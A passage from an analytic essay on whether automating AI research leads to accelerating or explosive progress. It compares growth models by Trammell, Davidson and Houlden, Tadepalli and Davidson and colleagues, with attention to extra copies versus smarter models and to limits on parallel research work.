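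One commentator on Trammell's paper goes further and expects such direct communication and learning on the job to largely solve the coordination problem in the longer term. Serial depth would remain, since even perfectly coordinated copies have to wait for training runs. The commentator also reports that Davidson has criticised Trammell's model, and finds the criticisms sound when the model is used to predict when AI will automate research, but not when it is used to predict what happens afterwards.

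### Smarter copies instead of more copies

The stronger reply is that much of the growth in research labour won't come from extra copies. Trammell accepts that individual copies can become more intelligent. He adds that AI researchers presumably won't leave to found a rival company, and some growth models suggest that their staying would help progress enormously.

Greenblatt estimates that a millionfold rise in effective compute, or about 20 doublings, might bring only 1,000 times as many copies. Davidson and Houlden count each doubling of training efficiency as about two doublings of software, because it makes the models more capable as well as cheaper. Together, these estimates imply that about 40 doublings of software might bring only about ten doublings in the number of copies.

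If all 26 doublings over a year at the median values were extra copies, the number of copies would rise 67-million-fold. If only a quarter of the doublings were, it would rise about 90-fold. To stay ahead of the copies, the ceiling would then need to rise by 19 per cent with each doubling of software, rather than 100 per cent. This makes the first of Trammell's cases look much more achievable.

In an online discussion of the simulation, one of its authors said that most of the progress would probably come from greater intelligence, not from running more copies. The author conceded that a constant λ is extremely unrealistic for literal copies at such numbers, but argued that this roughly cancels out another unrealistic assumption, that gains in intelligence can be converted into extra copies. The model assumes that extra copies never stop helping, which is fine if gains in intelligence never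 stop helping.

The defence is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the conversion. The author calculated that the model's median values make research four times as fast for every tenfold rise in effective training compute. A separate calculation, using AI 2027's survey of researchers, gave only 2.2 times. The author thought this suggested that the model may overvalue intelligence, though the lower figure implausibly implied that a company would do better to run twice as many copies of its present model than to double the effective compute used to train it.

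Without the conversion, the case for acceleration is weak. Davidson and Houlden also estimate r for improvements that only let the same chips run more copies, and get a value between 1 and 2. But that estimate omits the last three steps in the table above, which lower r from 4 to 1.2. If those steps apply in the same proportion, r for extra copies alone is between 0.3 and 0.6. On these figures, more copies could not sustain an acceleration unless they were also getting smarter, even without a ceiling on parallel work.

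### Two growth models from 2026

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) builds this distinction into the model. He objects to formulas in which enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, because they imply that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

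He therefore separates efficiency, the amount of research AI can do per unit of computing power on tasks it has mastered, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. Each has its own version of r:

r for efficiency = λη/β

r for capability = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

When technology improves by 1 per cent, efficiency rises by η per cent and the share of tasks that only people can do falls by μ per cent. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. Both values of r have to be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating with fixed computing power and human labour. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do eventually limit progress, and if only capability improves, the company has to spread the same computing power over more and more tasks.

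Tadepalli estimates from recent data that r is 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. The ranges are wide, from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Progress accelerates without limit in 49 per cent of his simulations, and efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 per cent.

λ appears in both conditions, as a constant exponent with no ceiling. Tadepalli doesn't need a value for it, because the data give each r directly, for the same reason that they give only a ratio of λ to β elsewhere. But his results show how little room there is if AI teams differ from the human teams that produced the data. If people had a λ of 0.6, the efficiency condition would fail once AI copies had a λ below 0.56. The capability condition would hold down to 0.17.

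Efficiency gains in this model act like an increase in the number of AI researchers, so a limit on parallel work would weaken the loop where it is already weakest. Tadepalli attributes 45 per cent of the uncertainty about an explosion to the rate of efficiency progress, more than to all the other inputs combined. He also leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so his 49 per cent is the chance that AI labour can sustain the loop if neither shortage limits progress.

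*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in other sectors as well as software. In the model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity, meaning infinite growth in finite time, within six years.

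The model is the kind of growth model that Trammell criticises, so the six-year figure probably assumes no ceiling on usable research effort. His criticism applies to only part of the mechanism, though. A second robot factory doubles robot output even if a second research team discovers nothing new, so ordinary production can keep growing and continue to fund research. The extra money alone would buy more copies and more simultaneous experiments, which wouldn't help if tools for parallel work are the scarcer input. But research in other sectors could also produce faster chips, which would shorten the delay from each training run. A company improving only its software might be unable to avoid that delay.
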